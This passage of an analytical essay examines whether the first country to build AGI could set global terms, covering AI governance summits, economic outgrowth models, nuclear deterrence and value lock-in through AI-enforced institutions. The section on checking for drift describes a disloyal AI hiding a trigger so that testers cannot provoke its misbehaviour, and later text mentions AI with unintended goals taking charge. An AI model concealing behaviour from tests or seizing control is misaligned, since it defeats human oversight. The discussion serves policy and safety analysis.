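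China's 2025 governance plan favours the United Nations, but the new World AI Cooperation Organization is outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes. Beijing has tried to connect the organisation to the UN. The founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the official account).

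The organisation's aims are broad ("beneficial, safe and fair" AI), and it has not yet shown that it can write rules that anyone follows. China's influence here comes from convening governments and offering them things they want, such as training and affordable models. Rapley adds that Beijing presents its domestic AI regulations as a template to trading partners that adopt Chinese AI, so access to Chinese products may also add to its influence.

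American withdrawal also made room for China. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the United States declined to sign the final declaration. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* quotes an American scholar at the Shanghai conference in 2026 as saying that his country had "completely ceded the AI-governance agenda to China". That seems exaggerated, given how little the Shanghai body has done so far. But a technical lead can't be what sets the agenda if a country with weaker models can even appear to be taking it over.

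### Paris and Bridgetown

The French AI company Mistral is respected but isn't at the frontier. President Macron nevertheless brought together about 50 participants, including heads of government and the leaders of major laboratories, in Paris and online in November 2026. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) lists his priorities as independent public assessments of advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

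Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signers promised ways to shut systems down, and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the document is too weak. The document provides for outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

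Macron got signatures from two of the leading American laboratories without their government's participation. That is a success for a convener, but he probably got them because the promises were mild. OpenAI and Anthropic already published their own safety policies, and the Call doesn't make access to the French or European market conditional on keeping its terms. Britain hopes to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). There it would need agreement from both governments that stayed out in Paris.

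Two weeks later, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports. He also wants countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses.

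The United Nations has no frontier models and no market from which it could exclude others, so it can only convene governments and lend legitimacy to their agreements. That was enough to start the nuclear negotiations of 1946, but the Baruch Plan failed once a great power objected, despite the commission's ten votes in favor. Trump has already objected to global regulation of AI. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, which leaves his deadline to a successor.

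### Countries outside the contest

Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, also said in Bridgetown that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Guterres said that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it. Aditya Vashistha, a computer scientist at Cornell University, similarly objects in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026) that most of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

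These countries object to an American-led order they had no part in writing as well as to a Chinese victory, because either would leave them following someone else's rules. The hotline and the promise about military decisions might make everyone safer, but the United States and China agreed on them without consulting other countries.

The nuclear treaties show that countries without a technology can have some influence over its rules. The superpowers needed other countries to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave Mexico and others without the bomb some leverage to press for its parts on civilian technology and disarmament. Those countries have complained ever since that the nuclear powers did too little to disarm. India considered the treaty discriminatory, refused to join, and later built its own weapons. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country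 that had them signed it.

The participants in Bridgetown asked for practical help as well as a say in decisions. They proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies pay for regional pools of AI chips, so that every country would have a basic amount of computing power. They also urged support for an international effort to keep the most advanced models under human control.

The United States could supply much of this computing power, since American companies design most of the best chips. But some of the countries it might hope to win over, including Indonesia and Brazil, have already helped found China's organisation. If Washington wants their votes on AI rules, a reliable supply of those chips would probably help more than another six months' lead over China.

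## Whether one country could set the terms for all without winning a war

Treaties and standards need other countries' agreement. A country that produced most of the world's goods and owned the best technology would need much less of it, and might reach that position without attacking anyone. It is harder to see how nuclear weapons could deter a country's economic growth than how they can deter an invasion.

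### From an AGI project to a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could turn into a world government without anyone planning it. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the note as unfinished work. In the note's argument, the builders must first decide whom the AGI should obey when its written rules are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board, which would then control the AGI and every later system the AGI helped to build.

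The next step is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress keeps speeding up. After a large enough explosion, the project would have AI far beyond human ability and, unless someone stopped it in time, a decisive strategic advantage. It could still give power away, for example by publishing its model, but nobody could force it to.

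For one country to set the terms for all without winning a war, the builders must know how to make AGI do what they intend. The intelligence explosion also has to be fast, continue for a long time and need little help from outsiders such as foreign chip makers. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but accepts that nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated it would be. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling, because its own government could take it over first.

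Some of the powers Forethought lists disappear if nuclear deterrence holds. The project could not safely disarm a nuclear rival, and a huge new army would be of little use against one. The project could still automate almost the whole economy, outmanoeuvre foreign governments, persuade rivals not to build their own superintelligence, and claim the resources of space. The economic route is the easiest of these to quantify.

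### Outgrowing everyone else

If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the one that starts eight times larger stays eight times larger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that AGI could end this stability. Once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more AI and robots, which produce more output to reinvest. Growth would then accelerate, most of all in the largest economy.

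Forethought illustrates this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. When the larger economy's output reaches infinity, an economy that began at half its size has only doubled. Real economies would hit physical limits first, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

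The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, but if all the other countries had the same technology and traded with each other, they would behave like one economy three times as large and would outgrow the United States. So a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world by size alone. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could give the United States that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would go from 25 to about 70 percent. But Britain's rise took generations, and even at its peak Britain produced only about a tenth of world output.

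A country trying this would also have to manage without some of its suppliers, such as the Dutch company ASML, whose machines are needed to make the best chips. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that already produced more than half of the world's output would still do so afterwards, and it could threaten to cut trade to get better terms instead of actually cutting it.

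Forethought finds the objection about copying more convincing. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technology invented elsewhere. AI can also spread this way, through distillation, and a rival can buy a robot and take it apart. Other countries also have most of the world's workers and factories. An American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, which would leave Germany with the robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop American companies from making profitable sales, which would make the United States poorer in order to make other countries poorer still.

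Forethought doubts that the United States would set the terms for other democracies by itself, unless a small group had seized power in the United States. It thinks a coalition is more likely. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, and they could extend today's chip controls to keep AGI from authoritarian countries.

But if the United States needed its allies to keep the coalition above half of world output, those allies could demand a say in the rules. They would also have reason to worry that part of the coalition would later outgrow them too. Forethought compares this to 51 people out of 100 joining together to outgrow the other 49, after which 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. It thinks a shared commitment to democracy might prevent this.

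### A worked example

Suppose a country with 25 percent of world output gets AGI first and grows 30 percent a year, while the rest of the world grows 3 percent. These rates are illustrative. The ratio of the country's output to everyone else's would grow about 26 percent a year (1.30/1.03 ≈ 1.26). The country would produce half of world output after about 4.7 years and 90 percent after about 14.

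If the rest of the world learns to grow as fast as the leader, the leader's share stops rising. The level it reaches depends on how long the others took to do so.

| Time until the rest match the leader's growth | Leader's final share of world output |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 28% |
| 1 year | 30% |
| 2 years | 35% |
| 5 years | 52% |
| 10 years | 77% |

Being first would therefore do little by itself to let a country set the terms for all. A two-year lead would make it richer and more important, but the other countries would still produce almost two thirds of the world's output. If they then caught up and formed a trading bloc, the leader's 35 percent share would start to shrink, provided Forethought is right that larger economies grow faster.

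Faster growth shortens the lead that the country needs. Forethought estimates that the stock of robots, factories and other physical capital might double about once a year after AGI. If the leader's whole economy doubled every year, it would pass half of world output in about 20 months. To do so within a seven-month lead, its output would have to grow almost sevenfold a year. RAND, an American research organisation, estimated with a growth model that AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to growth. If that raised one country's growth to 6.8 percent a year while the others grew 3 percent, it would need about 30 years to pass half of world output.

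The table assumes that the others eventually catch up in growth, but a lead might instead reinforce itself. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, another RAND report, Sytsma (2026) models this possibility with a leader and a follower that differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Wider use can improve the AI and bring in income to pay for more hardware. Sytsma gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and simulated the next 20 years thousands of times with different assumptions.

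The follower caught up in only about 20 percent of the simulations, however long the head start was. A longer head start mainly made the gap larger. With a three-month head start, the leader reached 100 times the follower's income in 39 to 46 percent of simulations, depending on how quickly investment responded. With 24 months, it did so in 58 to 62 percent. To open a hundredfold gap in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster each year, close to the difference in the example above.

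These percentages are not the chances that such a gap will happen, because the range Sytsma chose for the effect of AI quality largely determines how often the leader pulls away. He picked the strength of each effect at random from a range, and in five eighths of the range for AI quality, a technological lead makes itself bigger. Simulations with this feature produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. In simulations where the gap grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. Sytsma also stresses that his result is "not a claim about coercive dominance".

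### The gap between American and Chinese models

According to the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed on this index by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

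Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI differ. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports Stanford University's conclusion that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. But a small difference in scores can take months to close. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI also thought the gap was widening, while independent measurements suggested it was roughly constant, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

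Estimates of the American lead changed again in July 2026, when China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. That week an unnamed Anthropic executive had put the company's lead over Chinese competitors at 6 to 12 months. Guancha's *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026) reports that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought the best open models might now be only two or three months behind. In a joint British and American government test of hacking ability, however, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The size of the gap depends on the task, and hacking may matter more to a government than the office work at which Chinese models do well.

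The gap between American and Chinese AI may now grow. New American chip rules and a crackdown on distillation are hitting Chinese developers at the same time, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access*. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap could reach nine months, which would be only two months more than the average since 2023.

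None of these estimates is close to the 4.7 years in the example, or even to 20 months. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would be enough only if the economy grew extraordinarily fast. A lead in growth could also be longer or shorter than the lead in models. China might match an American model within months and still lack the chips to run enough copies of it, while countries that rent the American model could start growing faster almost immediately.

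### Whether AI will spread slowly

Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and found that they took decades to spread through economies and armed forces. Electricity changed armies gradually, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Organisations had to change how they worked before they benefited much from a new technology. Ding sees the same difficulty in an experiment at OpenAI, where three engineers built a software product without writing any code themselves. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code, and their main job became designing the environment the AI agents worked in. A whole economy would have to make many such adjustments.

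Ding's argument makes growth of 30 percent a year soon after AGI look unlikely, but it doesn't show that rivals would catch up. For one country to outgrow the others, AI has to spread quickly through its own economy and slowly to everyone else's. Ding's evidence is mainly about how quickly AI would spread within the leading country. He also points out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, which suggests that China might be slow to benefit from AI even if its models were as good as American ones.

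A reader of ChinAI objected that Ding was too dismissive of AI that improves itself. Past technologies took effect slowly because people had to learn how to use them, whereas AI can do some of the learning and reorganising. AI is already speeding up AI research. Anthropic argues that this favours whoever has the most chips, because more computing power allows more experiments, which produce better methods, and models increasingly do the research themselves.

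The speed of software progress gives some support for this. Sytsma cites an estimate that improvements in AI software are equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, and that automating the research could make this three to six times faster. To set the upper limit in his model, he assumed that a quarter of the extra speed would become a lasting lead after rivals had copied what they could. Nobody has measured that fraction, and the leader's advantage depends heavily on it.

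Copying might also be too slow for other countries to keep up. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that spying and leaks happen at human speed, so a country well into an intelligence explosion would be hard to follow. The commenter thinks a head start of years would definitely be enough, and months might be. If progress sped up, a constant gap in months would also mean a growing gap in ability, since the leader would achieve more in the same number of months.

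But faster research doesn't by itself get factories built, laws passed or hospital procedures changed. AI could speed these up too, especially with good robots, though probably by less than it speeds up software. So AI may take less time than the decades Ding describes, but economic dominance within a couple of years would require much more than rapid progress in the laboratory.

### What a nuclear-armed rival could do about it

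Forethought's analysis of economic growth leaves out military responses, but a country that expected to be left far behind would consider them. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy examines the theory that great powers would attack a rival's AI projects to prevent it from building superintelligence alone. He lists China's options in order of severity. They start with cyberattacks on data centres, covert sabotage and the assassination of researchers, then escalate to missile strikes and, at the extreme, nuclear explosions high above the United States that would destroy electronics across the country.

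Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to take away nearly all its power. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through such attacks, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Together these give about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. The figures are personal judgements about a sudden leap to superintelligence, which is more frightening than falling behind economically.

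Delaney uses "disempowered" to mean that either the Communist Party has lost power or China is no longer a great power. A nuclear arsenal protects the government against a foreign army but doesn't keep the country's economy among the world's largest. A government that expected to stay in power while its country became less important would have much less reason to risk nuclear war.

A Chinese threat of nuclear war over a falling share of world output would therefore not be credible. Carrying it out would destroy far more than China stood to lose, and there would be no obvious moment to act, since growth has no clear trigger like an army crossing a border. Delaney points out that AI development also lacks clear red lines, although vague ones can still make a rival careful. A nuclear threat is also less likely to make a country hand over its AI than to stop it from invading. Missile strikes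 on American data centres would be a similarly weak threat, because American nuclear weapons deter attacks on the United States just as Chinese ones deter attacks on China.

Cyberattacks are more plausible, since states already carry them out against each other, but a well-defended project might survive them. Withholding supplies is also plausible. Forethought thinks other countries could threaten war, or restrict supplies of essential chipmaking parts, to get access to the leader's model. China, which refines most of the world's rare earths, could restrict those. But the leader would look for substitutes, so threatening to cut off supplies would work best early on.

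Sytsma's simulations suggest that timing matters most when AI improves itself. In them, the follower tried to restrict the leader's chips and other hardware once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent of the cases with it. Acting earlier raised the 12 percent to about 25 percent.

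A rival's nuclear threat would become more credible if the growing economic gap put its arsenal in danger. A country with 90 percent of world output could spend more on missile defences and tracking submarines than its rival's entire economy produced. The rival might then decide to act while its weapons still worked. So the economic route avoids war only if the leading country can convince its rivals that it won't use its wealth to disarm them. Forethought recommends giving excluded countries major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. Delaney suggests that the United States could adopt a rule that its AI must not help overthrow foreign governments, though he doubts that Washington would want to bind itself so tightly. China would also need some way to check that the AI had been given this rule.

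A country whose nuclear arsenal survives can keep foreign AI out, censor its own citizens, reject inspections and stay out of treaties, even with a small economy, as North Korea shows. Nuclear weapons help protect North Korea's government from invasion, but they have not ended the sanctions against it or given it much say in the world's rules. China would be far larger and richer than North Korea even after falling a long way behind the leader. In the worked example, the rest of the world keeps growing at 3 percent, so it is about 50 percent richer by the time the leader reaches 90 percent of world output. If China could still grow without the leader's trade, it could refuse the leader's terms without becoming poorer than it is now.

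Nuclear weapons would do little to preserve China's influence abroad, for the reason Goldstein and Salib give about proxy wars. China could not use them to make Brazil buy Chinese models or to keep its influence on a standards committee.

Countries without nuclear weapons would have less protection. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* considers the possibility that countries without their own frontier AI permanently lose the ability to compete in world markets and politics, though it says reality may be more complicated. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* warns that a dominant power might want such a country's land, a military base or a natural resource. That country could bargain with whatever the leader still needed, such as minerals or specialised machinery, and its position would be stronger if China could still offer it a usable AI system.

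## How long the winner's values could last

The fourth premise in the case for racing is that the winner's values would last. Political victories are usually temporary. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies destroyed it. Anyone who expects the first country with AGI to set the world's values permanently has to explain why its victory would last when most don't.

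Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, give the fullest explanation of how the winner's values could last. They assume that AI can do every relevant task, including physical work, at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that people could use such AI to build an institution that faithfully pursues almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, and say much less about how likely it is.

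The work grew partly out of *Value lock-in notes* (Riedel, 2021), an unfinished report in which the physicist Jess Riedel argued that an AGI whose goals were already stable could fix them permanently. The later paper also considers what an institution could do if its AI systems sometimes changed their goals.

### Why human institutions change

When a ruler dies, the successor may have different values. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged, so most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons.

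People in institutions also forget what the founders meant. Writing preserves words, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a technology they never saw, so later readers have to guess, and their guesses reflect their own times.

A ruler also needs soldiers, police and officials, and a coup can succeed when enough of them join it or stand aside. New technology can change what people believe, as the printing press did when it helped Protestantism spread. Foreign countries can invade, and their prosperity can also weaken a regime. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier.

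AGI could remove several of these causes of change. Machines that don't age could replace mortal officials, and loyal military robots would not join a coup. New technology and foreign influence are harder to remove. New inventions stop threatening a regime only when nothing important is left to invent, or when the regime is so far ahead that no invention could topple it. Foreign influence stops mattering only if something like a world government exists.

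### Storing the values

The institution first needs a record of its values that never changes. Cosmic rays and ageing parts can occasionally flip a 0 stored on a computer to a 1. The institution can correct these errors by keeping several copies and going with the majority.

Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 in 100 chance of flipping on any day, and every night the computer corrects any copy that disagrees with the majority. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip on the same day, which has a chance of about 3 × 0.01², or 3 in 10,000. With five copies, at least three have to flip, and the chance falls to about 10 × 0.01³, or 1 in 100,000.

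Real hardware is much more reliable than this. In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. Finnveden assumed a daily majority vote and a 1.5 in 100 billion chance that a given bit flips on any day, a rate for ordinary computer memory. His method gives these results.

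| Copies of each bit | The petabyte after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only 0.4% of the bits have never flipped |
| 3 | About 2 million bits are wrong |
| 5 | 99.99% chance that every bit is right |

Majority voting doesn't help when all the copies fail together, for example in an earthquake, so Finnveden added complete backups in five places around the world. If each backup has a 0.1 percent chance of failing on any day, and someone replaces it within a day, the chance that at least one is always working is 99.96 percent. Five copies in each of five places need 25 times the original storage. Trammell wondered whether this would handicap a civilisation that had to compete with others. Finnveden replied that it would take few resources if it protected only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers.

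These calculations show that a file can stay unchanged for a very long time if a working civilisation keeps supplying electricity and new hardware, but not that anyone will keep interpreting it the same way or doing what it requires.

### Interpreting and enforcing them

A written constitution leaves gaps that its authors did not foresee, so Finnveden and colleagues would store a mind as well as a text. The mind could be an AGI that has discussed difficult cases at length with the founders or, if the technology arrives, a digital copy of a founder's brain. When a new question comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the stored mind and asks it, because a fresh copy has had no experiences since storage that could have changed its values.

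The fresh copy still has to learn about the world before it can judge, and how others brief it may influence its answer. The institution could start many copies, give them the facts in different orders, and let them compare their conclusions. It could also show a less-informed copy a summary of what a better-informed one wants to do, and ask the less-informed copy whether the plan breaks a rule it never wanted broken.

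The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more concrete version in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant government trains an AGI to understand a constitution and enforce it. The government designs all police and military robots to obey that constitution, and to consult the AGI when the text is unclear. From time to time it reloads the original AGI to check that the enforcing systems have kept their goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what they meant.

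Enforcement would probably be affordable. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, rented for about ten dollars an hour, and the price of computing has fallen for decades. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that even having AI watch every person all the time would use only a small part of a rich post-AGI economy. They think much less monitoring might be enough, as long as the institution could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

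### Checking for drift

To be useful, an AGI has to keep learning, which might change its values. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and an AGI's values could be too. If so, locking one file would not be enough to protect them.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest frequently resetting AI systems to a version that has passed thorough tests. Several systems could do the same job independently, so that a random change in one would stand out. Supervisors who had seen less of the potentially corrupting material could approve or reject each decision. The institution could also simulate a crisis that would give a disloyal system a chance to betray it.

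Tests can miss a disloyal AI because testers can't produce every situation it might meet. For example, an AI could plan to misbehave only when it sees the prime factors of a certain enormous number. The testers can't calculate those factors, so they can't trigger the misbehavior, but the AI could recognize the factors instantly by checking them. The institution could supervise an AI more closely whenever it meets something unprecedented, or examine its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. Nobody can yet read a large model's goals reliably enough for the second approach.

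As a last resort, the institution could forbid the kinds of thinking that tend to change values. It might stop philosophical research or even give up new technology. Finnveden and colleagues hope few institutions would do this, but the possibility makes them especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years. They consider storage and the defence of a dominant institution well established, but are less sure that AI systems could keep their goals. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid.

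Their optimism depends partly on the absence of competitors. A dominant institution could make do with AI systems at about human level and spend as much as it liked on controlling them, because it could ban more powerful ones. But if a country with serious competitors kept resetting its AI systems, did each job several times and avoided new ideas, a less careful rival would overtake it.

### How much power the institution needs

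Finnveden and colleagues describe two ways the institution could get enough power. A large majority of the world's economic and military powers could agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. Or the institution could have "uncontested military and economic dominance" at least for a time and use it to stay dominant.

The institution could not have uncontested dominance if a rival had a second-strike capability, because it would have to keep others from building weapons of mass destruction and the rival would already have them.

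An AI institution, however, might survive a nuclear war better than a human government would, because it could scatter copies of its software and equipment and run on power that doesn't depend on sunlight. An institution whose only goal was its own survival might therefore ignore a nuclear threat. But an institution meant to protect a population could not ignore it, since the population would die. Almost everyone who wants to spread a political system through AI wants living people to benefit from it.

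Nuclear rivals can take the other route, agreement, which AGI might make easier. The two sides could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise, so neither would have to rely on the other's promises. MacAskill points out that both countries would need a way to verify that all their police and military AI followed the treaty. Such an agreement might last far longer than an ordinary treaty but, like the nuclear treaties, would probably leave out elections and free speech.

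Competition between several powers could also prevent lock-in altogether, as Finnveden and colleagues accept. They say lock-in might still happen through a compromise, or if each power made its own system stable and their dealings with each other became predictable because attacking was much harder than defending.

Mutual nuclear vulnerability makes that outcome more plausible, because it rules out invasion as a way either regime could end. MacAskill thinks a country could use AGI to lock in its institutions at home without ruling the world. China's government could do this even if it reached AGI a few years after the United States. So someone who wants to race in order to prevent a permanent dictatorship should not expect an American lead alone to prevent one in China.

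### Whether competition would end

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky describes lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his argument about how much this century matters. He co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Riedel and Finnveden have both worked, and later joined Anthropic. He thinks technology could remove ageing, natural disasters and the limits on what a government can monitor. He is less sure that it could remove competition between societies, because advanced governments could still attack each other or negotiate under the threat of attack.

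He gives three ways this competition might end. The first developer of AI that automates science might gain the equivalent of several centuries of progress within months, which could concentrate power on Earth. The major powers might divide up the galaxy and agree never to attack each other. Or settlements in space might be easy to defend. The winner of the race decides what lasts everywhere only in the first case, and nuclear deterrence is supposed to prevent the conquest that would make this possible.

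Competition could also lead to a predictable outcome, even if no one locks anything in. Karnofsky describes a future in which the hardest-working, most productive and most aggressive digital beings fill most of the galaxy. In that case, competition would wear away the values of the country that reached AGI first, whatever they were.

The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of a book that MacAskill published before Finnveden and colleagues' paper, he argues that living forever does not keep values stable. Cities, clubs and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software can last forever too, but people keep altering it, and it "consistently rots". He also thinks that immortal beings could go on competing, so MacAskill's argument requires one power to take over the world. The only route to this that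 Hanson finds in the book is a very sudden leap in AI ability, which he doubts will happen.

Finnveden and colleagues have a partial reply, because their argument doesn't rely on immortality alone. An institution run by AI could restore its early systems from a backup and use them to check the present ones, which no city can do with its founding council. Hanson also points out that programs often stop working because everything around them changes, even when every bit is intact. That is harder to answer for an institution with rivals. A dominant institution could slow the changes around it, but a country in a technological race would have to keep modifying its systems.

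Another argument for eventual lock-in is that the future is long. Karnofsky points out that a society can enter lock-in at any time but may never leave it. If the chance of entering it were 1 percent per century, the chance of it happening within 10,000 years would be about 63 percent. But this argument gives no special role to whoever builds AGI first, because the values locked in would be those of whoever held power at the time, perhaps thousands of years later.

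### Mistakes that every copy shares

Majority voting works when errors are independent. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who commented on *AGI and Lock-In*, describes a case in which they aren't. A civilisation has locked in the aim of maximising pleasure, and one of its AI systems finds an argument that seems to show how to produce twice as much pleasure with the same resources. The argument is wrong, but every copy approves the change because all the civilisation's AI systems share the same flaw in reasoning. The civilisation then abandons its original aim while believing that it is pursuing that aim more efficiently.

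Finnveden agreed that this would be an open problem for any civilisation that keeps thinking about its values. A civilisation that stopped doing so could avoid the problem by giving most AI systems narrow jobs and letting none do anything resembling ethics, but he called this a bad idea. Dai replied that how much value lock-in would destroy matters more than whether it is technically feasible, because few people would want to use even the only reliable method if it lost 99 percent of the future's potential value.

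In the same discussion, the philosopher Michael Plant noticed a tension between fears of lock-in and fears that nobody will be able to control AI. Locking in chosen values requires AI that reliably does what its makers intend, and many people who worry about AI doubt that it will. Finnveden replied that control may be achievable with enough time, and that his paper makes no prediction about whether people will take that time. If they don't, he and his colleagues expect AI systems with unintended goals to end up in charge.

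Current models are far from stable enough to preserve a winner's values permanently, as Perplexity's retraining of DeepSeek R1 shows. A government with sole control of a model might want it to be easy to correct. But permanent lock-in needs far more reliable methods than any developer has today, so a country that cut back on safety research to win the race would be neglecting work that could make its values last.

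### Whether the winner would want it

A winner that could fix its values permanently might choose not to. Finnveden and colleagues think it possible that almost nobody would build an institution whose goals they could not later change. Speaking to the podcaster Robert Wiblin in February 2026, MacAskill advised against trying to fix today's best guesses forever, because they may contain mistakes that nobody can see yet. Forethought's *Better Futures* includes "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open.

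People who want democratic values to win permanently face a difficulty, because a democracy lets later voters reverse what earlier ones decided. A democracy that fixed its current policies on speech, property or religion forever would no longer be much of a democracy. It could instead, without contradiction, make elections permanent and leave their results open. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which an institution resists every change except those that come through channels it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection.

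Leaders also have reasons to want more stability than they would admit. MacAskill thinks anyone with power has a reason to keep it a little longer, whatever they value, because someone worse might replace them. AGI could also speed up wars and revolutions so much that leaders might need a more stable society just to stay safe for the rest of their lives. They could then extend the measures they already had in place.

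### Early choices that persist without being permanent

Influence can be important without being permanent. MacAskill prefers the term *persistent path-dependence*, which applies to an early event if it could easily have gone another way, its consequences last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's existence, and they make the future predictably better or worse. His example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligence. Even if the winner's system of government changed dramatically over time, it might still lead to a different future from the one the loser would have created.

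MacAskill also describes how a temporary advantage might grow, a process he calls *lock-in escape velocity*. A world government might be secure for only ten years at first. During those years it could develop the means to stay in power for another 20, and then for another 40.

This works only if the government's annual risk of falling drops faster than the periods lengthen. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of falling in each period. Its chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, would be only 35 percent, and would keep shrinking towards zero after that. If the risk instead halved each period, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the government would have about an 81 percent chance of lasting indefinitely. MacAskill's example is a world government with no outside enemies. A country facing a nuclear-armed rival has much less control over how quickly its risks fall.

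MacAskill guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, in how good the long-term future will be. He attributes most of that reduction to events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He also expects rapid AI progress to make one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others, since even a small lead could become decisive. The case for a lasting effect is weaker if there is a balance of power.

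His historical example is the American constitution. Its framers did not control what happened after their deaths, but recognisable versions of some of their liberal values have survived for about 250 years and become more influential. The constitution also changed greatly, having protected slavery until 1865. Such early influence can be very valuable, but later generations decide what to do with it.

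### Comparing lifetimes

The lifetimes of existing arrangements give some idea of how unusual an AI-enforced institution would be. Model versions have the shortest lifetimes. OpenAI added GPT-4 to ChatGPT in March 2023 and removed it in April 2025. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models for as long as the company exists. This preserves the models' values, but those values have no influence once people stop using the models.

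Technical standards can last much longer. ARPANET, the American network that preceded the internet, switched to TCP/IP in January 1983, and the internet still uses it. IPv6 dates from the 1990s and still hasn't completely replaced IPv4, the older addressing system. Replacing a standard requires many people to change their equipment, so a standard can survive long after its designers lose power. But TCP/IP is a famous success, and some standards don't last. Its rival X.25 has largely disappeared.

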